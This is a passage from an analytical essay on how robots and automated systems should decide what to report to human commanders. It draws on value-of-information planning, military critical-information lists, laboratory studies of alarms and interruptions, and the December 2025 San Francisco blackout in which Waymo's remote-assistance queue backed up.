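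It is hard to say how often the flaw matters. Heckerman and colleagues cite an early test in which a myopic approach did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease. The flaw may matter more when a robot makes several observations of the same building, since weak signs of damage often add up.

### Goals and values the robot may get wrong

So far we have assumed that the robot knows which decision the commander faces, what the options are and how much each outcome is worth. Critics can fairly object that real robots seldom know all this.

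The calculation can include part of this uncertainty. If there is only a 50% chance that the commander is choosing between these routes, the report is worth 0.5 × 36 = 18, and the robot should still send it. At 10%, the report is worth 3.6, and the robot shouldn't send it. Dong and colleagues do something similar by treating the user's goal as unknown and averaging over the possibilities. But the robot can only average over possibilities in its model. If the commander is considering a third route that the model doesn't include, the calculation gives no weight to facts about that route.

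Future decisions raise a similar difficulty, because a fact that is irrelevant now may matter later. The robot can store the fact and reassess its value for a new decision, but only if it learns about that decision in time. I think this is some reason to report more generously, since a commander with a correct map doesn't have to tell the robot about every plan.

The robot's utilities can be wrong without changing whether it should send a report. In the route example, the report is worth 36 and sending it has a cost of 5, so sending it would be a mistake only if the robot had overestimated its value more than sevenfold. Small errors matter more when the decision is close. If the robot has found just one sign of damage and route B is worth 80, the report wouldn't change the commander's choice. But if the commander actually values B at 90, the same report is worth about 7 points, and the robot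 should send it.

Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, prove a general version of this. They study teams of software agents that send a message only when its value to the team exceeds the cost of delivering it by radio. If every estimate is within some factor of the truth, estimation errors can change the decision to send only for messages whose value is within that factor of the cost. In their simulated search-and-rescue missions, only 21% of candidate messages had a value within a factor of about 2.7 of the cost.

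They then deliberately corrupted the estimates. With estimates typically off by a factor of seven, the teams still met their targets with 1.3 to 9.6 times fewer uses of the radio channel than the best fixed schedules. Values that ignored a message's content were much less reliable. In the basic search task, teams using them needed about 75% more radio capacity than the fixed schedule.

This is a good reply to the worry about imprecise numbers, but it doesn't answer the worry about missing goals. If a robot values a fact at zero because it has overlooked what the commander is planning, multiplying that value by seven still gives zero, so the proof doesn't guard against this error.

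I think the most serious objection is that the robot may be wrong. EVRI scores every choice using the machine's probabilities, which Horvitz and Barry call the gold standard. If a robot wrongly concludes that a route is clear, it will calculate that its evidence would not change the decision, and so it won't report it. The commander might have spotted the error but never sees the evidence. Horvitz and Barry acknowledge that the models may be incomplete, and list as future work a system that can judge its confidence in its own conclusions and recognise when a person is likely to have deeper insight.

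Vista-III reduced the danger by highlighting readings instead of hiding the others. If the calculation went wrong, an engineer might look at the wrong reading first but could still find the right one. A robot that reports by voice can't keep unreported facts in view, so it would need to store them where the commander can look them up.

### An algorithm for rescue teams

Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, built these ideas into an algorithm for teams entering buildings whose maps may be out of date. When a robot learns something new, such as a blocked passage, it estimates how the team would do under three options:

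- ignore the discovery and keep to the old plan;
- change its own plan and say nothing;
- change its plan and tell everyone.

To choose between ignoring a discovery, using it silently and telling everyone, the robot keeps an estimate of each teammate's map and works out what that teammate would do. Telling everyone carries a set penalty. Changing plans silently carries a less obvious one, because teammates who still have the old map will predict the robot's movements wrongly. If options tie, the robot prefers to ignore the discovery, then to use it silently, and last to tell everyone.

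Unhelkar and Shah tested the algorithm on simulated grids in which about a fifth of the squares were obstacles. Each robot started with a map that was wrong about 30% of the squares, and could see only the squares next to it. A mission succeeded if every robot reached the person in need of rescue before a deadline. The comparison teams either never communicated or followed a stricter rule under which a robot could not use a discovery without announcing it. These results are for missions in which each message cost 1 point:

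| Grid and team | Trials | Success: ConTaCT | Success: must announce | Success: no messages | Messages: ConTaCT | Messages: must announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, two robots | 50 | 84% | 86% | 84% | 5 | 45 |
| 10 × 10, five robots | 50 | 70% | 78% | 52% | 32 | 95 |
| 25 × 25, five robots | 20 | 35% | 40% | 35% | 21 | 53 |

ConTaCT cut messages by 60% or more in every setting compared with a stricter rule, though slightly fewer missions succeeded. The stricter rule also weighed whether each message was worth sending, so the 60% figure does not measure the saving over robots that report everything they notice. Much of the saving seems to come from letting a robot go around an obstacle without mentioning it, which any well-designed robot under a human commander would presumably do already.

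On the smallest and largest grids, ConTaCT teams succeeded no more often than teams that never communicated. Selective reporting clearly helped only on the middle grid, where it raised the success rate from 52% to 70%.

The ConTaCT teams' lower success rate was probably not due to the penalty for sending messages. When Unhelkar and Shah removed that penalty, ConTaCT teams still sent only 43 messages, against 112 for the teams that had to announce, and their success rate was still lower, at 70% against 78%. Extra information without a penalty should never hurt an ideal decision-maker. The gap of four missions in fifty could be chance, but we would also expect it if robots with faulty maps sometimes rated a useful message as worthless. EVRI carries the same risk when the machine's own model is wrong.

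In *Enabling human-robot rescue teams* (Hardesty, 2016), MIT's account of the work, Shah says the team had not yet tried the system with people, but she is willing to bet that human-robot teams "will fail miserably" if the system constantly tells the person spurious information. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) later presented CommPlan, a framework for deciding whether, when and what a robot should communicate to a person it is working with.

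### Newer planners

Recent planners apply the same test in richer settings. Rezazadeh and colleagues simulated missions in which six agents usually searched a grid for eight survivors. Their method met the same targets as carefully tuned periodic reporting while using the radio channel 1.2 to 8.5 times less often. It also saved more survivors in the standard rescue task (93.6% versus 90.0%).

Their results give less support to detailed modelling of the recipient. One version estimated how each message would change teammates' choices, much as Horvitz and Barry's fuller measure does. Simpler versions filtered out irrelevant observations, then valued a message by its length or the age of its contents. The detailed version was significantly better in only one of 15 comparisons, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Valuing sets of messages jointly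 did not improve completion time across 1,800 paired missions, though there may have been less to gain because the ordinary method already bundled observations.

One reason may be that few messages mattered much. In a sample of 914 decisions, a single message changed a teammate's next target only 6–12% of the time, and sometimes the change slowed the mission down. Reporting everything was faster when there were only two agents or plenty of radio capacity. That fits the theory, since a report needs little value to be worth sending if it uses almost no scarce capacity. But the limit here was radio capacity, and a human commander's attention can be scarce even when the radio link is excellent.

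Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, use a language model to make the comparison. Their planner lists what it is assuming about the surroundings and its partner, arranges the assumptions in a tree, and attaches an action to each branch. A message is one possible action, alongside things like opening a cupboard or walking to another room. The planner scores each action as

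(likelihood that the assumptions hold × gain if they do) − cost

The language model estimates the likelihood and the gain. The effort depends on how far the agent must walk or how long the message is. In a set of simulated household tasks, pairs of agents using the planner with the small model GPT-4o mini finished in about 43 steps and sent 1.7 messages on average. Four planners that relied more on conversation took 47 to 64 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages.

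Sending fewer messages was not enough. When Seo and colleagues removed the part that builds the tree, the agents sent only 0.26 messages but took about 47 steps. The full planner apparently did better because it sent some messages that were worth the time.

Seo and colleagues also had twelve people work with three versions of the agent. One used the full planner, one never communicated, and one sent a message before every physical action. People rated the version with the full planner highest for appropriateness, usefulness, efficiency and trust. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work and that silence made the agent's intentions unclear. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and compared the planner only with two extremes. It did not test whether the planner would beat a simple rule, such as reporting every blocked route once.

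## The case for letting the commander set the terms

One advantage of a rule such as "report every blocked route once" over a clever planner is that the commander can write it. The commander also knows the plans and priorities that a robot has to guess. People who take the third position therefore think the commander should decide what the robot reports, either by instructing it beforehand or by asking during the work. The robot still has to notice things, but it no longer has to judge how much they matter.

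### How military commanders do it

Military headquarters had this problem long before they had robots. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) says that the volume of sensor data now overwhelms the intelligence staffs of large US Army units, who struggle to tell critical information from irrelevant data. The standard remedy is a list of commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs), which US joint doctrine defines as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making" (quoted in Bolton and Prescott, 2024, *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*).

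The list consists of priority intelligence requirements, which concern the adversary and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own side. For a search commander, a blocked stairwell would fall under the first type and a robot's failing battery under the second. According to the Army's planning manual, quoted in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025), a requirement applies only to the commander who specified it and only for a specific operation.

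Bolton and Prescott recommend that the staff first list the decisions the commander will probably face, then work out what the commander would need to know to make each one. The staff then write the result as an if-and-then statement, in which "if" covers the adversary or the surroundings, "and" covers the commander's own forces, and "then" names the decision. A search commander's version might read, "If the west stairwell is blocked, and a second robot is within five minutes of the ramp, then consider sending that robot up the ramp." This does roughly what the EVRI calculation does, except that people do it in advance and the commander approves the result.

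Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), an advisory paper from the body that oversees joint training, recommends drawing up the list of requirements during planning rather than in the operations room once the operation is under way. It also warns senior commanders against keeping requirements for decisions they have already delegated, because these create unnecessary reports and slow subordinates down. By the same reasoning, a commander who lets a robot choose which stairs to take has little reason to demand a report of each choice.

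Commanders also want to hear about some events that require no decision. Headquarters list these as notification criteria, or "wake-up" criteria. Under this practice, called reporting by exception, the staff interrupt the commander for events on the list and leave the rest for the next scheduled briefing. In one sample list from Joint Staff J7, the death of a coalition soldier is in the most urgent category, and loss of contact with a command post is in the next once it has lasted two hours. In another, the staff report a minor clash with the enemy to one of five senior posts and a major clash to four of them. The paper recommends that headquarters specify who must be told, how soon, and whether an email is enough.

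These criteria cover events that the decision-based view misses. A soldier's death may not change anything the commander will decide tonight, so a calculation based only on that decision would give the report no value. Most commanders would still want to be woken, and they can put the event on the list without linking it to a decision.

The lists often become outdated. Bolton and Prescott report that many headquarters lack efficient ways to keep their requirements relevant as circumstances change. Salerno describes a case from Warfighter 25-01, an exercise in which the US Army's 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing gave the enemy time to set up air defences, so the division switched to a slower plan built around its artillery and aircraft. It revised its friendly force requirements only after a review halfway through the exercise, by which time it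 had crossed both rivers. Salerno says the delay created a blind spot. The revised list was better, but he thinks continual revision would also have shown how much the new plan depended on forward refuelling points for the aircraft.

### What a robot version would contain

A robot could work from the same kind of list, with a threshold for each trigger and a log for everything else. A search commander might give it these terms:

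| Event | Threshold | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Route differs from the commander's map | Any route in the current plan | Speaks at once |
| Person found | Any | Speaks at once |
| Battery running down | Less than ten minutes to spare after the trip back | Sends a text |
| Equipment on loan | Still out after 15 minutes | Sends a text |
| Any other change | None | Adds it to the log |

Under these terms, the loan in the search-and-rescue story would have gone into the log, and the searcher would have heard about it only if the equipment came back late. The arrangement also has some ethical appeal, because the searcher would have agreed to it beforehand.

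The thresholds need more care when the commander has several robots. Suppose each robot meets one of these conditions once every 20 minutes. One robot would send three reports an hour, which is manageable, but ten together would send one every two minutes. A commander who writes the list with a single robot in mind may therefore get too many reports from a larger group, even if every robot follows its instructions.

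Reporting by exception also makes silence ambiguous. It should mean that nothing on the list has happened, but a robot with a dead radio is silent too. The robot can't report this failure, so the commander's console has to raise an alarm when a robot stops checking in.

### Soldiers who could ask whenever they liked

A commander can also set the terms by asking for reports. *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people do this when they are free to choose. Twenty-nine soldiers from the officer candidate school at Fort Benning, Georgia, moved along a fixed route through a simulated town and clicked on every enemy soldier or armed civilian they saw. Meanwhile, a robot travelled through another part of the town and sent information only when asked. Soldiers could press one button for a text count of the threats near the robot, or another for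 a picture with the threats marked.

The researchers varied how quickly people appeared on the soldier's own route:

| | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People appearing per minute | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Requests to the robot per route | 11.7 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy at spotting threats | 91% | 97% | 88% |

On average, the soldiers asked for a report once every 12.4 seconds. The robot had something new to report only every 10 seconds, so they were asking for nearly every update. But the experiment gave them a strong reason to keep checking. They had to judge whether the robot's route was safe, and the route counted as unsafe if the robot sent three unsafe reports in a row, which a soldier who checked only now and then could easily miss. The average is therefore weak evidence of how often a commander without that task would want to hear from a robot.

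The drop in requests at the fastest pace is more useful. Soldiers asked for significantly fewer reports at that pace than at either of the other two, which didn't clearly differ from each other. They cut back when there was more to watch, and the robot didn't have to measure anything. Barber and colleagues take this as early evidence against having a robot report on a fixed schedule.

This is weak evidence about people who are overloaded, though. The soldiers' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three paces and averaged below 30 out of 100 at each. Barber and colleagues suspect the main task was too easy. Under a heavier workload, people might stop asking for reports altogether, perhaps when a report would matter most.

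Soldiers who asked for more reports were also better at judging whether their own route had been safe (correlation 0.56). The reports themselves may not explain this, since they concerned the robot's route and reading them took attention away from the soldier's own. Barber and colleagues call the result puzzling and suggest that more motivated soldiers may have asked more and kept better count. The number of requests was almost unrelated to how well soldiers spotted threats.

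A commander could reasonably choose text or pictures as the default format before a mission and keep the other available. In the experiment, 22 of the 29 soldiers mostly stuck to one format whatever the pace, although 25 used both at some point. The number of reports is harder to fix in advance, since it changed with the pace and varied widely between soldiers.

Another part of the same study suggests that commanders who set their own terms may pick ones that are pleasant to work with but slightly worse for their decisions. The robot interrupted soldiers with questions, such as which of two buildings it should watch, and the researchers compared two ways of displaying the choice. Soldiers rated one display slightly more usable (81 against 78 out of 100) but chose correctly more often with the other (57% against 45%). Usability ratings were similarly misleading in Wright's first RoboLeader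 experiment.

### Asking compared with being told

Barber and colleagues did not compare soldiers who asked for reports with soldiers who received them automatically. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, made a comparison of this kind with explanations. They set up a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft, where someone working with the researchers played the part of a remote robot. The robot sometimes departed from the plan, and the experiment had four versions:

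- the robot explained every departure automatically;
- it explained only if the person asked;
- it explained only if the person asked, and the researchers had given people some implicit training in asking;
- it acknowledged requests but never explained.

The training led to more communication than automatic explanation did, but it didn't improve the team's performance or its shared awareness of the situation. Both were best when the robot gave a moderate level of explanation and offered information without being asked. Chiou and colleagues stress that communication is itself a burden when time is short. Someone who has to ask must notice that there is something to ask about, ask the question and take in the answer, while someone who is told only has to take in the information.

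This is a good reason not to rely on requests alone, but a much weaker argument against letting the commander set the terms. The robot that explained automatically did so only when it left the plan, and any commander could set that rule.

The commander might also want the last word in an exchange. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* with 32 people aged 18 to 26, recruited through a university. Participants watched a road for threats while a simulated robot searched a building. When someone entered the area, the robot asked whether its description of that person was right. The exchange ended there for 15 participants once they had answered, while for the other 17 the robot then said whether it agreed.

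When traffic was heavy, people whose robot replied took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify an armed person, compared with 4.0 seconds for the rest. They also blinked for longer, which the researchers treat as a sign of mental effort, but they did not rate their overall workload higher. Wright and colleagues suggest that the feedback made them feel more competent and so hid the extra effort. If so, a commander may not be the best judge of how much effort a robot's replies require.

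The two groups did not differ in trust in the robot, situation awareness or how accurately they answered its questions. Overall, the amount of traffic mattered more than the robot's style. The groups were small, and the researchers say that many of the comparisons on identifying people and vehicles had too little statistical power, so they relied on the size of the differences instead of significance tests.

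The result modestly supports having the robot log routine acknowledgements instead of announcing them. It doesn't justify a robot that never argues, because the exchanges in this experiment had no effect on what happened next. A real robot that disagrees with its commander may have seen something the commander hasn't.

### Catching up after an interruption

A log is useful only if a busy person can quickly find what they need in it. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, studied this problem in people who monitor aircraft on a map for dangerous changes, such as a plane turning towards them or switching on its targeting radar. In experiments by St. John, Smallman and a colleague, people with only the map missed as many as 48% of the significant changes that happened during interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. They missed 30% even while watching. These results count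 against display designers' common assumption that people will notice such changes when they look back at the screen.

People miss changes in a scene because they remember much less of it than they think. To spot a change unaided, a person has to recall the earlier scene in detail, match each object to its earlier counterpart, and compare them. After an interruption, they may have no detailed memory to compare. People also tend to overestimate how well they spot changes, so a commander may wrongly feel up to date.

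St. John and Smallman draw four principles from this: the computer should detect changes itself, announce them unobtrusively, give an overview that helps people decide what to look at first, and show details only on demand. Their tool, CHEX (short for "Change History EXplicit"), keeps a table of changes at the edge of the screen. Each row gives the aircraft, the time and a brief description. The user can sort the table, for example by seriousness. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights every other change involving it.

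Some alternatives did worse than CHEX. Instant replay, which shows the missed period at high speed, was worse than having no tool at all, because people still had to spot the changes themselves and missed what was happening now while they watched. Another display circled every aircraft that had changed. People took 29% longer to find critical changes with it than with CHEX, because the circles cluttered the map without showing which change mattered most.

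A robot's log could work much the same way. A commander who has spent five minutes with a casualty could sort the entries by urgency, see "west stairwell blocked, 10:02" near the top, and select it to see the place on the map. The log still needs rules about what counts as a change, or it will fill with trivia. St. John and Smallman suggest simple filters, which they call trip wires, and argue that even crude ones can free a person to look for subtler things.

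Showing details immediately sometimes works better than hiding them until someone asks. When people supervised a mission and received messages from their team, it worked better to put new messages directly on the map and hide only the older ones. St. John and Smallman think that people returning from an interruption may benefit from seeing what is new immediately, because catching up is then their main job. While they are busy monitoring, the extra clutter is harder to justify. The tool's designers obtained these results in the laboratory, with users who were watching aircraft and messages, not commanding robots. The finding that people miss changes is better supported, since it agrees with a large body of psychological research.

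### Changes the commander does not suspect

Critics point out that a commander can't ask about a change they don't suspect. Advance instructions have a similar weakness, because they can't cover events that nobody foresaw.

There is evidence that people often fail to ask. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues in which people remotely guided a robot through a congested area. The participants and the robot could question each other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any. They said they could infer its state from its performance, and some of their explanations revealed misconceptions about how it worked. The soldiers at Fort Benning asked constantly, but their task required it. A commander who thinks everything is fine is probably more like Fong's participants.

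The Army uses the term "exceptional information" for information that would have answered one of the commander's critical requirements if anyone had foreseen the need for it. Staff are supposed to watch for it and raise it even though it isn't on the commander's list, according to Honorato and McConnell's *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, which draws on the 2024 edition of the planning manual. In one of the paper's examples, from a training exercise, a warrant officer with ten years on radar crews saw that an awkward piece of ground would hide the unit's radar better than the textbook position. The enemy never found the radar, and the unit used it to destroy the enemy's guns. Recognising the opportunity took experience and an understanding of what the unit was trying to do, and a robot may have neither.

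Supporters can reply that triggers and requests fill each other's gaps, especially if the commander writes the triggers well. A trigger can be broader than a particular event. Marine Corps University teaches that critical requirements help commanders identify significant deviations from their picture of the battlespace. A search commander can do the same by saying, "Tell me if any route I am planning to use differs from my map." That covers the west stairwell even if the commander has never thought about it. The commander needs to know which assumptions the plan depends on, without having to guess which will fail.

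The log helps with changes that no trigger covers, because the commander can ask what has changed without having to ask whether a particular stairwell is blocked. It still fails if the commander doesn't look in time. If a robot records an unlisted hazard at 10:02 and the team sets out at 10:05, opening the log at 10:15 is too late. Checking the log before every major decision would help, and so would a small counter of unread entries.

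The commander's list won't cover urgent changes that nobody foresaw. The commander could permit the robot in advance to interrupt for anything unlisted that seems serious enough, much as the Army expects of its staff. This brings back the robot's own judgement, which the position was supposed to avoid, but less now depends on it. If the robot wrongly dismisses an unlisted fact, the listed triggers still work and the fact is still in the log. None of the experiments above tested this combination with people commanding robots, so the case for it rests on reasoning about each part separately.

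The combination also takes work to maintain. A military commander has a staff to draft and revise the requirements, but a search commander may not. Bolton and Prescott suggest that headquarters keep a running list of common decisions and the information each one needs, so planners don't start from nothing. A rescue service could likewise prepare a standard list for its robots and let each commander adjust it. Revising the list during a mission is harder, as the 1st Armored Division found. A robot could help by pointing out entries that have probably expired, such as a trigger for a stairwell the whole team has already passed.

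## When do more reports make command worse?

People who favour full reporting assume that a commander loses little by having to skip an unwanted report. People who hold the other two positions assume that an unwanted report does some harm. It could hide an important item among unimportant ones, lead the commander to ignore the robot, or delay action while somebody deals with it. These harms need different remedies. Better sorting would help a commander who overlooks things on a crowded screen, but not one who has stopped believing the robot.

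### Relevant reports that people could not use

Irrelevant reports make useful ones harder to find. In 2016, researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and several partners published two experiments on a less obvious case, in which every report was relevant.

In the first experiment, 24 of the laboratory's civilian employees hunted targets on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed there until one of the participant's four units reached it. Text reports gave each target's position, but half of them were wrong by one square. Participants received one, five or nine reports per target, all within 16 seconds, and the old reports stayed on the screen.

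Several reports can settle what a single report can't. If one puts the target at C7 and another puts it at C9, the target must be at C8, because no report is wrong by more than one square. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly caught targets much faster with five reports than with one, and gained less from going up to nine. People gained nothing:

| Reports per target | 1 | 5 | 9 |
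|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to capture | 19.1 seconds | 21.1 seconds | 21.1 seconds |

The differences between these times are not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra reports slowed anyone down, only that people got no benefit from valuable information. A robot that decides what to send by calculating EVRI would have rated many of the extra reports as useful, because that measure assumes a commander who uses evidence perfectly. Horvitz and Barry's fuller measure, which predicts what the person will do with a report, would have done better if its predictions were right.

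The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One partner read the reports and marked likely targets on the map, and the other sent units to catch them. In half the pairs, each partner saw only the information for their own job, while in the rest both saw everything.

Seeing everything made no significant difference to how fast the pairs caught targets, but people who saw everything rated their own situation awareness lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partner less (3.42 against 3.76). The researchers suspect that they used the extra information to second-guess their partner's decisions. In these pairs, captures also took longer when the delay between one partner marking a target and the other acting on it varied a lot, which could mean that some participants were trying to do both jobs.

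A commander who receives all of a robot's information might also be tempted to do the robot's work. But people rated their own awareness after each round, so the scores may reflect lower confidence rather than a poorer grasp of the situation. Their partners were also human, and people may not second-guess a robot in the same way.

The same experiment tested the effect of telling people how reliable each source was. Two sources supplied the reports, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs with accurate reliability labels took 11.2 seconds per target, pairs with no labels took 13.2, and pairs with swapped labels took 17.0. Only the slowdown from swapped labels was statistically clear. A robot should therefore add a confidence figure to its reports only when that figure is fairly certain to be accurate. An ambiguous figure can also mislead, as the age of the information did in Wright's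 RoboLeader study.

Letting people choose how much they see does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2009 experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Some received a single extra item about the forecast, such as the probability of freezing, while others could ask for any or all of the items. The group that could choose did worse than the others. Most of its members asked for several items, although many narrowed their requests as they learned which ones helped. This is some evidence against having a robot report only what its commander requests, at least until the commander has had some practice.

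### A robot that speaks during an emergency

In these experiments the extra information was text on a screen. A robot that speaks takes up its listeners' time more directly. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) studied this at Cornell University with a robotic version of a crash cart, the trolley of drawers that holds a hospital team's emergency supplies. Eighty-four people, in teams of three or four, tried to resuscitate a dummy patient. The cart, controlled by a hidden researcher, helped them find supplies and reminded them when to give medication.

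Each team worked through three five-minute procedures. In one, the cart said the drawer number aloud when someone needed supplies and flashed its lights as a reminder about medication. In another, it flashed the right drawer and spoke the reminder. In the remaining one, it gave no help. People reported the lowest workload when the cart spoke about supplies and used lights for reminders, and the highest when it gave no help.

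In the earlier pilot studies, the robot hindered people because its phrases were too long. When it said "Kindly open drawer 1", people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish. The researchers cut the phrase to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so that nobody had to count them. They also dropped alert sounds because, although the sounds were short, people could not tell what the robot was recommending.

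The study can't show which part of the better version made the difference, because speech and lights swapped roles at the same time. Tanjim and colleagues suggest that the answer depends partly on where people are standing. People can hear speech from anywhere in the room but may miss a light if they aren't near the cart. But speech adds noise, and the researchers warn that in small, loud rooms it could worsen alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to alarms because they hear so many.

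Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, tested the cart at a training event for 115 health workers. The test was harsher because professional actors playing the patient's family cried, shouted and interrupted with questions. Each team had a cart that spoke, a cart with flashing drawers, or an ordinary cart. People with the speaking cart reported less effort than either of the other groups. The flashing lights did not clearly reduce reported effort.

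Frustration was slightly higher with the robot than with the ordinary cart, though the difference was not significant. The researchers noticed that people asked for items that were not in the cart and the robot never told them so, which may explain the difference. One of the robot's operators suggested adding the sentence "That item is not in this crash cart." The robot may have caused trouble by reporting too little, even in a noisy room full of busy people.

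The evidence is modest. Only 45 people at the training event filled in the workload questionnaire, and a combined test of all its scales found no significant effect. Both studies relied on what people said about their own workload, and neither showed that the robot saved time or prevented mistakes. Still, they suggest that a few well-chosen words can lower a busy team's workload, so cutting reports will not always relieve a busy commander.

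### False alarms and misses

In the crash-cart studies, a hidden person chose what the robot said. A robot that decides for itself will sometimes be wrong. It can report a problem that does not exist, which is a false alarm, or miss a real one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a robot checks 1,000 places in a damaged building, and 10 of them are dangerous. On a sensitive setting it detects 90% of the dangers but also raises an alarm at 5% of the safe places. On a strict setting it detects 70% and raises an alarm at 1% of the safe places.

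| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers reported (out of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 10 |
| Share of reports that are true | 15% | 41% |
| Dangers dealt with if the commander checks every report | 9 | 7 |
| Dangers dealt with if the commander checks only as large a share of reports as are true | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Most reports are false on either setting because dangers are rare. The last two rows show why people disagree about generous reporting. The sensitive robot is better if the commander checks every report. But only about 15% of its reports are true, and if the commander therefore checks only about 15% of them, the strict robot is better, even though it misses three times as many dangers.

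In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people behaved roughly as in the last row, responding to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This may seem odd, since a small chance of a serious danger is usually worth checking. The table assumes that the commander can't tell true reports from false ones before checking. If the robot gave a reason with each report, the commander could choose better which ones to check.

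The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. A commander who knows that the robot misses things will keep looking at the raw camera feed, which takes attention but may help the commander catch what the robot missed.

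In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students who had to track a moving target while an automated aid watched a set of gauges for them. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. A plausible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily, and conclude that if a system's alarms are often wrong, they can't trust it when there is no alarm either. This result favours the strict setting, although it comes from a small laboratory study in which no lives were at risk.

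Outside the laboratory, the evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that the great majority of alarms from patient monitors needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. Neither study was an experiment, and the nurses who heard the most alarms may also have been the busiest, which would slow their responses whatever they thought of the alarms.

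Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Just under half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

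This is likely because controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and judge each alert for themselves. A nurse in another room has to walk to the bedside to find out whether an alarm is real. A commander whose only view of the building comes from the robot is more like the nurse, so the cry-wolf effect is a concern. This difference suggests that, instead of withholding alarms, the robot could send evidence with them, such as a picture of the blocked stairwell, so the commander can quickly dismiss false ones.

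### The San Francisco blackout

During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many questions that the remote staff answering them fell behind. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

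Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers took longer, which left some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

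A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. An increase of less than 40% in requests has turned a brief pause into a wait long enough to block a junction.

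The delay a question causes therefore depends on how many other cars are asking. With 150 cars in the queue, each extra question ahead of them adds three seconds to every wait, or seven and a half minutes in total. If a car counted only the few seconds a person needs to answer when deciding whether to ask, it would leave out nearly all of this delay.

Waymo has not published the real numbers for that evening. Waymo (2026) later reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. By the fan-out formula, one person can serve 43 cars only if each car runs on its own for 42 times as long as it takes to help it. If an answer takes 30 seconds, each car can request help about once every 21 minutes. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when different cars run into trouble at different times, but in a blackout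 many cars send the same question at once.

The cars' questions also seem to have delayed more urgent messages. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

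Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and said the surge in requests had delayed both its help for the cars and its answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. If so, routine questions from cars held up calls from people dealing with an emergency. But the surge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because city dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes in total.

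The size of the disruption is also uncertain. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to continue. (SFCTA's summary gives more than 1,500 stalled cars, which seems to confuse stops with cars.) The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops didn't involve dark signals, since ordinary traffic can also cause such stops. The city says its own records undercount the problems because its staff were attending to the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the power cut.

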